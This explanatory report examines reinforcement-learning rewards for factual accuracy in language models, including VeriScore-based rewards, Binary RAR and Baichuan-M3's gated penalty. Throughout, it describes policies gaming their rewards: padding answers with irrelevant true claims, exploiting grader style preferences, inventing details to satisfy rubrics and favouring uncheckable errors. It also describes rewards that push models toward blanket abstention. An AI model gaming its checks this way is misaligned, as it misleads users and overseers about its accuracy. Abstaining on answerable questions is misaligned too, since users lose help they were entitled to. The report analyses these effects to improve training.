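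Checks that require less work during training have drawbacks. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses checklists and reward models prepared in advance, so it needs no searches during training. Preparing them took about 20 hours, though developers can reuse them. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead compare the whole answer with retrieved documents in a single pass, which they found two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward. This avoids repeated reading but doesn't produce a count of supported claims.

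### How much of the gain is real

The Meta researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and check claims during training, and the original VeriScore's two smaller, specially trained models to do so in the final tests. This makes it less likely that the policy merely learned to exploit one model's mistakes. But both versions follow the same steps and give credit for any supported claim, relevant or not, so a policy that exploits the method itself would score higher on both.

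No human checked the results. The researchers cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human fact-checking. Amatya and colleagues later provided some evidence on the checker, VeriScore, though not on Meta's model. Two of them labelled 300 claims from their own experiments without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

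The reported precision may therefore be too low, which is reassuring in an evaluation but a problem in training. If a third of the checker's "unsupported" verdicts are wrong, the policy can lose reward for stating obscure but true details, which adds to the pressure toward familiar facts that many web pages repeat.

When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Even when VeriScore was run twice with the same evidence source, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

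Attempts to repeat the training have had mixed results. In the Qwen3-8B experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, incorrect claims fell sharply, as measured by a different claim checker. *Only Say What You Know* trained five models with a version of the Meta reward. Llama-3.1-8B said more without becoming more accurate. Its average precision barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while VeriScore's recall measure, which is based on the number of supported claims, rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. On a particularly difficult set of questions, its precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1% as recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%. The study's three Qwen3 models gained at most 2.2 points in average precision.

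Amatya and colleagues also found only small gains when they followed Meta's recipe. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual questions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. They did about a tenth as much reinforcement learning as Meta and updated only a small set of added weights, so this isn't a full test of the method, but it does show that the improvement doesn't appear quickly or automatically.

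Their policy's accuracy also fell from 41.6% to 23.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The reward doesn't seem to have caused this drop, since nearly all of it was already present after the supervised stage. During reinforcement learning, 38 wrong answers became right and 42 right answers became wrong. The reward could still plausibly encourage wrong guesses, because an answer with no claims earns nothing from the reward's first term.

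Meta's main experiments trained only one model, with 8 billion parameters. A larger model stores more facts, so it might add more true details and pad its answers with fewer generic ones. It might also be better at producing padding that the judge accepts. The largest model in the repeat experiments, Qwen3-14B, improved modestly in both precision and recall. That is too little evidence to settle how the reward would affect the much larger models most people use.

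## Answers that score zero when a retrieved page contradicts them

The Meta reward depends on a count of supported claims, which a policy can raise by adding true statements that nobody asked for. Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the count with Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which scores the whole answer 0 if retrieved web pages contradict anything in it and 1 otherwise. They first posted the method in October 2025. The 2026 ICML version covers more models but reports the same main results for Qwen3-8B as the original, with hallucination down by 39.3% in long answers and 54.4% in short ones.

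### From saved web pages to one verdict

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 selected those whose answers contained checkable facts. The reward then works in four steps:

1. Before training, the researchers search Google with the existing answer to each prompt and save up to ten pages. They drop any prompt with fewer than three.
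2. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. For each answer, a program that ranks text by shared words picks the eight closest passages from the saved pages.
3. The grader, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages in one go and looks for contradictions, such as a wrong date, name or cause.
4. The answer scores 0 if the grader finds a clear contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

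The grader is instructed not to count missing information as an error, and to give a 1 when the answer includes something the passages don't mention, as long as nothing contradicts it.

Testing for contradiction rather than support makes the reward less sensitive to a bad search. If all the passages are irrelevant, a test for support would reject every claim, including the true ones. Binary RAR would instead give all eight answers a score of 1, so the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

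### What changed in Qwen3-8B

The researchers compared Binary RAR with several other ways of training the same model. In the table, the long-answer column gives the average share of claims that evidence didn't support, in biographies and in answers about other, often obscure, subjects. The short-answer column gives the share of wrong answers on two question sets, PopQA and GPQA. The last column averages scores on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, including AlpacaEval.

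| Training | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitation of its most precise answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs chosen for precision | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Claim precision (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
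| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The quality judge, which rated answers from 0 to 10, made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's rating by only 0.1, so a policy received little extra reward for getting the fact right.

On biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per biography. About five remained, more than a third of the claims it still made.

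For short answers, the test instructions told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. It rarely did so before training, but afterward it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, which cover both famous and obscure subjects, and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA and 21.7 on GPQA (the original abstract gives these figures as percentages). Correct answers also fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the instructions required an answer to every question, accuracy was as good as before training, so the model had kept its knowledge and become more selective about when to answer.

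The results for general abilities need more caution. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of the ability tests in the table, so some of the stability is built into the procedure. They also stopped the claim-precision run after 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others, because its results on these tests were getting worse. Its AlpacaEval score had still dropped by 23%. The hallucination comparison is therefore between runs of different lengths, which could partly explain the three-point gap in long answers. The gap in short answers is much larger. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR also led clearly in long answers, with 37.7% unsupported claims compared with 46.9%.

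### What the KL penalty preserves

The ICML version includes a theoretical argument that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers. The argument concerns the best possible policy under the KL penalty, and a short derivation gives the same result.

Let *A* be the share of the starting model's answers that score 1, and *m* the share after training. All answers that score 1 are worth the same, so changing their odds relative to one another would increase the KL penalty without earning anything. The same is true among the answers that score 0. The best policy leaves both sets of relative odds alone and changes only *m*, which reduces the objective to

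*m* − β × [*m* ln(*m* ÷ *A*) + (1 − *m*) ln((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *A*))]

The bracket is the KL divergence. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

*m* ÷ (1 − *m*) = exp(1/β) × *A* ÷ (1 − *A*)

For any reward, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives from this rule that training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an error-free answer by exp(1/β).

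Suppose 80% of the starting model's answers to a prompt contain an error that the grader would catch. The odds of an error-free answer are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies these odds by 2.72 to give 0.68, so 59.5% of answers still contain an error. At β = 0.5 that share is 35.1%, and at β = 0.2 it is 2.6%. The effect of a given β depends on the starting error rate, so the same setting can change the share of answers with errors slightly on one prompt and drastically on another.

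GRPO pushes harder than this formula implies because its standard version, which the researchers used, divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that for scores of 0 and 1 the exponent becomes

1 ÷ (β × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *p* is the current policy's share of answers that score 1. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the division at least doubles the exponent. In the example with β = 1, repeated rounds of training would settle at about 32% of answers with an error instead of 59.5%. The relative odds among error-free answers still don't change, because they all get the same multiplier.

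### Why answers get shorter anyway

The average length can still change when those odds stay fixed. Suppose a model writes 5 claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right. Then 59% of the short answers are error-free, but only 12% of the long ones are. At β = 0.5, the optimum raises the share of short answers from 50% to 73%, and the average number of claims falls from 12.5 to 9.1. Long answers become rarer because a larger share of them contain errors, while the odds of any error-free long answer relative to any error-free short one stay the same.

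However small β becomes, the optimum can't shorten answers beyond the mix of lengths among the starting model's own error-free answers, which average 7.6 claims in the example.

In an experiment on the strength of the penalty, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a policy trained with β = 0.001 wrote very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The formula doesn't explain the difference, because exp(1/β) is so large at both values that the optimum would contain practically no rejected answers either way. A β of 0.001 doesn't always cause the problem, since the main Qwen3-8B run also used it and kept its AlpacaEval score.

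Dymetman offers a plausible explanation. The derivation assumes that a policy can assign any probabilities to answers, but a real network may be unable to drop the bad answers while keeping all the good ones in the same proportions. When β is small, raising the share of valid answers outweighs everything else, and the easiest way is to concentrate on a few answers that are almost sure to pass.

Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, which are valid if the first symbol matches the last. The policy can see only the previous symbol, so its simplest safe strategy is to repeat it. At β = 0.2, the three sequences that repeat one symbol make up 97% of its output, and the other six valid sequences almost never appear. At β = 0.1, a single sequence makes up 97%. The same kind of policy could have stayed much closer to the ideal mix. For a model answering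 factual questions, a brief and vague reply could be the equivalent of repeating the symbol. This is an inference from the toy model, and Dymetman describes the mechanism as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee.

Instead of relying on a small β, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2026) defines the target as the starting model's distribution with the wrong answers filtered out, and trains towards it with objectives that penalise leaving out correct answers. On a theorem-proving benchmark, this gave the best coverage at a given precision of the methods compared. However, a filter for factual answers would depend on a fallible checker, whereas proofs can be checked exactly.

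### One verdict or a graded score

The derivation also suggests why graded scores might change a model's style more. Suppose two answers are both free of errors, but a graded reward gives the first 0.95 and the second 0.90 because of their phrasing. At β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the first answer's odds relative to the second by exp(5), or about 148. Under Binary RAR, both answers score 1, so their relative odds don't change.

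Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three rewards that fall between theirs and VeriScore:

- The first turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward, with a pass mark of 0.5. It remained sensitive to style, and the quality of answers fell.
- The second used the share of claims that the pages didn't contradict. The policy learned to add correct but less relevant statements, and AlpacaEval fell.
- The third asked the Binary RAR grader for a rating from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the grader's preference for certain styles.

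Therefore, neither a pass-or-fail score nor a test for contradiction is enough by itself. Padding still raises the score under the second reward, whereas under Binary RAR an answer with one error scores 0 whether or not it is padded.

The same strictness discards information, because an answer with one error scores no better than an answer with twenty, and the policy gets no credit for partial progress. If only 2% of its answers to a hard prompt are error-free, there is an 85% chance that all eight answers in a group score 0, which gives GRPO no training signal. The researchers say they didn't use Binary RAR to choose examples for imitation or DPO because its rewards are so sparse. When an answer to a hard prompt does succeed, it will often be short or guarded.

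All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the effect of the grader's false alarms. If the grader wrongly marked 1% of true claims as contradicted, a perfectly accurate answer with 30 claims would score 0 about 26% of the time, compared with 5% for an answer with five claims. The grader's missed errors favor long answers instead, because every answer gets eight passages regardless of length, so a larger part of a long answer may go unchecked.

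The paper describes the VeriScore baseline as the percentage of correct claims and mentions no term for relevance or detail. The fall on AlpacaEval is therefore evidence against a plain precision reward, but much weaker evidence against the Meta reward, which includes a relevance bonus.

### Falsehoods that no page contradicts

Suppose an answer correctly states that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, and adds that she rehearsed her acceptance speech in front of her sister the night before. If the policy invented the rehearsal, the saved pages are unlikely to mention it, let alone contradict it, so the answer scores 1. A test that required the pages to support each claim would have rejected the one about the rehearsal.

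Checking whether claims are contradicted can give very different results from checking whether they are supported. In the sample that Song and colleagues used for VeriScore, inconclusive claims outnumbered contradicted ones by 15 to 1. A reward that penalizes only contradiction would let all the inconclusive claims pass, which may be the right result for some of them, since they may be true but obscure.

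The researchers found the pages by searching with an existing answer, so the pages cover what that answer discussed. If the policy's answer discusses other aspects of the subject, the pages may not address its claims, which makes false claims more likely to go uncontradicted. In principle, a policy could increase its reward without becoming more truthful by learning to replace checkable errors with uncheckable ones.

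The results suggest that the policy didn't learn, on a large scale, to invent details too obscure for the retrieved pages to contradict. The evaluation used different models from the training grader and counted a claim as a hallucination unless evidence supported it, so such details would have raised the hallucination rate. The rate fell substantially, including from 47.6% to 29.2% on the test set that emphasises obscure subjects. One possible reason is that a policy can't reliably predict which of its guesses the pages will contradict, so making fewer guesses is safer than making more obscure ones. A policy trained for longer, or a more capable one, might learn to predict this.

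### Why the policy doesn't always abstain

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, while an attempted answer scores 1 only if it is right. A policy that is right 90% of the time on some question would earn 0.9 on average by answering and 1 by abstaining, so the reward favours abstention even there, and only the KL penalty counteracts that preference.

In theory, the penalty is enough to produce the selective abstention the researchers wanted, provided the starting model already abstains occasionally, as Qwen3 does. Suppose the model answers a familiar question correctly 90% of the time, answers wrongly 9% of the time, and abstains 1% of the time. If training removed all the wrong answers and left the relative odds of the other responses unchanged, the model would answer correctly 98.9% of the time and abstain 1.1% of the time. On an unfamiliar question, where it starts with 1%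 correct answers, 95% wrong answers and 4% abstentions, the same change would make it abstain 80% of the time.

But removing only the wrong answers requires knowing which ones they are. The grader identifies them during training, while on a new question the policy has only its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. If 10% of a policy's attempts are wrong, and it can't tell which ones and can adjust only how often it abstains, the optimum multiplies its odds of abstaining by exp(0.1/β). A policy that started out abstaining 1% of the time would then abstain 2.7% of the time at β = 0.1, 60% at β = 0.02, and almost always at β = 0.001.

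Qwen3-8B, trained with β = 0.001, was far from that point. It still attempted 45% of the PopQA questions. When it did attempt an answer, it was right 40.2% of the time on PopQA, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. The limited training length probably held abstention back along with the penalty, so a longer run with the same settings could produce a model that abstains much more. Scoring abstention below a correct answer would remove the tie.

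### A second comparison

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) trained five models with Binary RAR and with a version of the Meta reward that includes terms for relevance and detail. Those terms make it a fairer comparison of the two rewards. The combined score in the table is VeriScore's harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Model | Precision: untrained | Precision: Binary RAR | Combined: untrained | Combined: Meta reward | Combined: Binary RAR |
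|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 62.7 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 63.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

For every model, the two rewards produce combined scores within 0.7 points of each other, and neither is consistently ahead. More surprisingly, Binary RAR hardly improves precision. Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original experiments it more than doubled, from 23.8% to 54.2%.

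The Llama models' combined scores rose because they made more supported claims, whereas Binary RAR shortened Qwen3-8B's biographies. Llama-3.1-8B's recall reached 81.0%, almost the same as under the Meta reward, which suggests a common cause. The Llama models don't normally reason before answering, so the researchers first gave them supervised training to do so, and this training may account for much of the change.

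Differences in method could explain part of the conflict between the two studies. They used different evaluation models and evidence, and may also have differed in prompts, KL penalty strength or training length. A short or tightly constrained run would leave a model almost unchanged, as happened with the Qwen3 models here. The researchers here were also testing Binary RAR as a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it than Chen, Asai and colleagues, who proposed it.

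The competing method uses supervised training instead of a reward. VeriScore rates each step of a model's reasoning, GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to rely only on the steps that pass, and the model learns to produce both the ratings and the revised answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8% but lowered its recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. The method had an advantage over Binary RAR because VeriScore supplied both its training labels and the final scores.

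The study also trained models to refuse when they were likely to be wrong, which lowered Qwen3-8B's combined score from 65.6 to 30.2. Refusing to give a long answer because part of it is doubtful also withholds the parts the model would have got right. VeriScore counts that loss, whereas Binary RAR would give the refusal full marks.

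## A medical model that combines a rubric with fact-checking

A reward that checks only for errors gives full marks to a refusal, while a rubric of required points can give full marks to an answer that also contains invented details. An obvious remedy is to use both. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale attempt to do this in a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan AI. The model has 235 billion parameters and, according to its model card, *Baichuan-M3-235B*, builds on Qwen3. During training, a rubric measures what an answer covers, a search agent checks its claims, and the penalty for false claims grows with the rubric score.

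### Why the rubric alone was not enough

The company's previous model, Baichuan-M2, had no fact-checker in its rubric training. As *Baichuan-M2* (2025) explains, a specially trained model wrote the criteria for each prompt, and each criterion had a weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights marked things an answer should not do. Baichuan-M3 keeps this part of the reward, which amounts to

rubric score = (weight of desired items present + weight of undesired items absent) ÷ total weight

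with every weight counted as positive. The grader had trouble with the undesired items at first. When the developers asked whether an answer conformed to the description of a fault, the grader often judged whether the answer was good or bad, not whether the fault was there. They solved this by writing separate instructions for the two kinds of criteria.

Baichuan-M2's answers tended to "cover everything", which made them redundant and tiring to read, so the developers added a bonus for brevity. The bonus was 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, so an answer of 1,600 tokens could receive 0.1 and one of 400 tokens could receive 0.2. They gave the bonus only when about four fifths of the answers in a group had passed a quality threshold, and never to the bottom fifth. On a sample of HealthBench, answers became shorter while scores kept rising.

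Dou and colleagues report that, besides longer answers, the rubric reward encouraged defensive templates and invented clinical details. They link the invented details to the policy's progress. Once it met the common criteria, it could gain more points only by adding rarer details, which it was more likely to get wrong. Baichuan-M2 used GRPO, which adds directly to this pressure because a criterion that every answer in a group meets has no effect on the advantages.

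A similar problem arose in simulated consultations when the reward was a single rubric score for the whole conversation. The policy collected more of the required information but also asked patients redundant questions. Penalising the whole conversation for repetition reduced the redundancy but made the questioning much less logical. The developers got better results by penalising only the exchange that contained the repetition.

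For health advice, the Baichuan-M3 paper blames Baichuan-M2's fixed rubric. Its criteria depended only on the question, so the policy could learn what those criteria usually rewarded. Baichuan-M3 has a core set of this kind and a second set based on the model's own responses. A language model drafts the second set from patterns it finds in answers that scored well despite hidden defects, and medical experts review the drafts. A new criterion enters the rubric only if the policy violates it often, and leaves once violations have almost disappeared over several rounds of training.

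Suppose the policy had learned to end every answer with the same paragraph of warnings. A new criterion could deduct points for warnings unrelated to the patient's question. Adding a criterion works for habits that someone can describe in advance, but it is much less useful against a false claim about a drug interaction in one answer, because the grader would still need the correct information to detect the error.

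### Checking the claims

The fact-checker handles individual errors of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model splits the answer into claims and removes duplicates. It also leaves out the wrong options that an answer to a multiple-choice question merely recites, since these would otherwise count as false claims.
2. The system groups claims with nearly the same meaning and picks one to represent each group.
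3. It gives more weight to claims that are central to the answer, such as the diagnosis, than to marginal ones.
4. It looks for a stored verdict on the same claim or a very similar one.
5. If there is none, a search agent consults authoritative medical sources, such as clinical guidelines, until it judges that it has enough evidence. It then labels the claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

The first and last steps address invented details. Dou and colleagues first used GPT-5 to extract the claims, but it was too slow for training, so they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it. That model found 72.8% of the claims GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% before the extra training. A version four times as large reached only 73.0%. More than a quarter of the claims GPT-5 would have extracted therefore never reached the search agent during training, and the policy would have lost no reward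 for any that were false.

Grouping and weighting claims reduce dilution, in which a policy lowers its factual penalty by padding the answer with true statements. The simplest penalty is the number of false claims divided by the total. If 2 of 10 claims are false, the penalty is 20%, and adding ten true claims halves it without correcting anything. But if the ten additions reword one fact, grouping counts them once, and the penalty falls only to 2 in 11, or 18%. If they are ten different trivial facts, giving each a tenth of the normal weight also results in 18%.

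The Meta researchers used a relevance bonus to discourage padding. Baichuan's method instead changes the count itself, much as *Core* had proposed for evaluation.

Storing verdicts saves time because one training step can produce thousands of claims, many of which recur across different answers to the same question. As the store grew, the proportion of claims with a usable stored verdict rose from under 40% to around 80%, and outside searches fell by about 85%.

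Reusing verdicts for similar claims has a serious weakness in medicine. "The maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult is 4 grams" is correct. Changing the 4 to a 6 would describe an overdose, but the two sentences are so similar that the system may reuse the first verdict for the second. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the system can confuse claims that differ only slightly in dosage, and they rely on the grouping and weighting steps to deal with this.

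Those steps seem unlikely to be enough. Grouping also relies on similarity of meaning, so if an answer gave both doses, only one of them might be checked. Weighting helps only if the dose is a minor detail, but in advice about medication it is often the most important claim. Training would therefore fail to correct some wrong doses, though it would not particularly push the policy toward them.

### A penalty that grows with the rubric score

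Counting claims more carefully doesn't stop a policy from avoiding the penalty by writing less. Dou and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rubric score:

reward = rubric score − gate × flagged share

gate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−50 × (rubric score − 0.85)))

The flagged share is the weight of the claims that fail the factual check, divided by the weight of all claims. The gate is about 0.007 at a rubric score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and 0.993 at 0.95. The policy thus learns to give a reasonably complete answer before errors reduce its reward much.

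The table shows an odd consequence of the formula. It gives the calculated total reward for answers with the same flagged share but different rubric scores.

| Rubric score | Gate | Reward with 8% flagged | Reward with 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

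With 30% flagged in both cases, an answer that scores 0.75 on the rubric earns more than one that scores 0.95, although the second covers more. Even a perfect rubric score earns less than a score of 0.80. A policy that couldn't reduce its errors would earn the most by leaving out some of the required points. A fixed penalty would not have this effect, because it would subtract the same amount from both answers.

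The reversal depends on the flagged share. Around a rubric score of 0.85, where the gate changes fastest, raising the rubric score by a small amount changes the reward by that amount multiplied by

1 − 12.5 × flagged share

This is negative when the flagged share is above 8%. Below that level, a higher rubric score always earns more. An answer that scores 0.95 earns less than one that scores 0.75 only when the flagged share is above about 20%.

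Errors also barely reduce the reward for answers that score below 0.75, which may matter more in practice. Suppose an answer scores 0.70 and the policy adds an invented detail that satisfies a criterion worth 0.02. The gate is then about 0.0015, so the addition raises the reward even if every claim in the answer is false. If the policy's answers to a difficult question never score above 0.75, the reward for that question remains almost purely a coverage reward throughout training, and the policy's knowledge is likely to be weakest on such questions.

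Yu and colleagues' *HARPO* uses the opposite order, awarding points for quality only after the grader finds no unsupported claims. This protects accuracy from the start but gives a weak policy a stronger incentive to write very little. Baichuan AI has also used quality thresholds elsewhere, for the brevity bonus in Baichuan-M2 and in the successor model described in Yang, Dou and colleagues' *Baichuan-M4* (2026), which earns a reward for shorter consultations only if their medical quality is high enough. A weak answer loses nothing important by missing a brevity bonus, so those thresholds are easier to defend than the riskier choice of waiving the penalty for false medical claims.

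### What the penalty changed

An experiment in the appendix to *Baichuan-M3* compares three rewards, each applied to the same partly trained model. The rubric alone raised the HealthBench score to about 0.68, but it also raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. Adding a fixed penalty based on the simple ratio of false claims to all claims reduced hallucination but lowered the HealthBench score. Dou and colleagues call this loss severe, but it can't have been more than a few points, because the chart's scale runs only from 0.64 to 0.68. The full method reduced hallucination to about 3.5%, roughly as low as the fixed penalty did, and kept the HealthBench score at about 0.665.

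This supports the claim that the full method is better than a fixed penalty. It doesn't show why, because the weighted count and the gate were introduced together. It also doesn't test for the reversal in the table. The average hallucination rates stayed at or below roughly 8%, which suggests that the reversal affected few answers. But some answers could have many more errors than the average, and these rates don't use the training reward's weights.

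Dou and colleagues also compared finished models. The last column of the table shows the hallucination rate, which they define by counting a refuted claim as 1 and an uncertain claim as one half.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 (32 billion parameters) | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% | 8.4% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% | 6.5% |
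| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% | 3.8% |

The factual penalty nearly halved both kinds of flagged claims in the model's responses and lowered its HealthBench score by 1.1 points. That drop may overstate the harm to users, since a model can lose HealthBench points by leaving out details that were only guesses.

Baichuan AI advertises a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2's. This is true when refuted and uncertain claims are counted together, but the advantage comes entirely from uncertain claims. GPT-5.2-High had slightly fewer refuted claims.

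For a patient, the number of false claims also matters. The small extractor found an average of about 47 claims per answer in its own test. At that length, the fall in the refuted rate would cut refuted claims from 2.2 to 1.2 per answer. The actual change also depends on whether the penalty made answers shorter, which the rates alone can't show.

The evaluation uses a stricter version of the fact-checking system from training. GPT-5 extracts the claims, and the search agent looks up every claim afresh instead of relying on stored verdicts. If the policy had benefited from confused dosages or from claims that the small extractor missed, the stricter version would probably have caught many of those errors. It could still miss mistakes in the search agent's own judgment, since the agent could wrongly accept the same false claim in both training and evaluation. Testing with a different checker,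 or having doctors review a sample of the verdicts, would give stronger evidence.

The released model also had other training stages. Baichuan AI used the factual penalty to train a specialist model for health advice, and trained other specialist models for clinical interviewing and general skills. A single model then learned from all of them, first by imitating their answers and then through further reinforcement learning. The appendix experiment is therefore the more direct test of the reward.

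All these results are for a model answering without tools. In January 2026, Baichuan AI released a version that retrieves medical papers and links each conclusion to the paragraph that supports it. The company put its hallucination rate at 2.6% (TMTPost, *Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model M3 Plus with “Evidence Anchoring” Technology*, 2026). The figure for Baichuan-M4, released in June, is 3.3%. *Baichuan-M4* warns that a cited source may not fully support the conclusion attached to it, so the citations still need checking.

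### False claims that match what the model holds

A policy can make a false claim because it has learned something false, or despite having learned the correct fact. Dou and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by probing the model's internal knowledge and comparing the results with the claims in its answers. They sorted the claims by whether the model's knowledge supported, partly matched, or contradicted them.

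For Baichuan-M3, 44.9% of refuted claims matched what the model had learned, compared with 39.7% without the factual penalty. Dou and colleagues use the term "honest errors" for such claims, which are wrong because what the model learned is wrong. The term describes only how a claim relates to the model's knowledge, so an honest error about a drug can harm a patient as much as any other error.

Dou and colleagues conclude that the remaining hallucinations are "predominantly honest errors", but 44.9% is less than half. The rising share is also easy to misread, because the total number of refuted claims fell. Multiplying the shares by the refuted rates gives a clearer picture, provided that the probe covered a representative set of the refuted claims:

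| Refuted claims per 1,000 claims | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's knowledge supports the claim (honest errors) | 18.6 | 11.0 | −41% |
| Model's knowledge partly matches it | 14.0 | 7.0 | −50% |
| Model's knowledge contradicts it | 14.2 | 6.5 | −55% |
| All refuted claims | 46.8 | 24.5 | −48% |

Claims that contradicted the model's knowledge fell the most, which fits Dou and colleagues' view that the penalty mainly taught the model to stay within what it knows. But honest errors, where the model's knowledge is itself wrong, also fell by about two fifths, and staying within that knowledge would not by itself remove them. The model may have learned to leave out claims it was unsure of, or it may have learned some of the correct facts. The probe doesn't show which explanation is right.

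A large share of honest errors isn't unique to this kind of training either. Of GPT-5.2's refuted claims, 58.2% matched the model's knowledge and only 9.2% contradicted it. For Baichuan-M3, 26.4% of refuted claims contradicted the model's knowledge.

The factual penalty for a refuted claim is the same whether or not the model believes it. A supported claim receives no penalty even if it contradicts the model's knowledge, as roughly 1.6% of Baichuan-M3's supported claims did. Any gain in honesty is therefore a side effect of penalising false claims. The measured size of that gain depends on how well the probe captures what the model believes, which is also a difficulty for other tests of model belief.

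## Short answers with a separate score for "I don't know"

Baichuan-M3's fact-checker has to split an answer into dozens of claims before it can judge any. A short answer, such as a date or a name, is easier to grade because the grader can compare it with a known correct answer. Padding a short answer gains the policy little, but guessing can still raise its score. Because the grader can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, the incentive to guess depends on the scores for wrong answers and for "I don't know".

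### When a guess pays

Suppose a policy has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever *p* is above 0, even if the policy is picking a random date for someone's birthday.

If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, the average value of a guess is

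*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive only when *p* is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the penalty for any threshold *t* as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

| Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Average value of a guess at *p* = 30% | At *p* = 70% | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0% |
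| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

A developer can get the same thresholds by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores *t* and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above *t*. Because standard GRPO rescales scores within each group, the two versions produce identical advantages. Binary RAR, which gives abstention the same score as a correct answer, corresponds to a threshold of 100%.

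### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why hallucination persists. They trace its origin to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has rarely or never seen. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

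Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave for a passable answer containing a hallucination.

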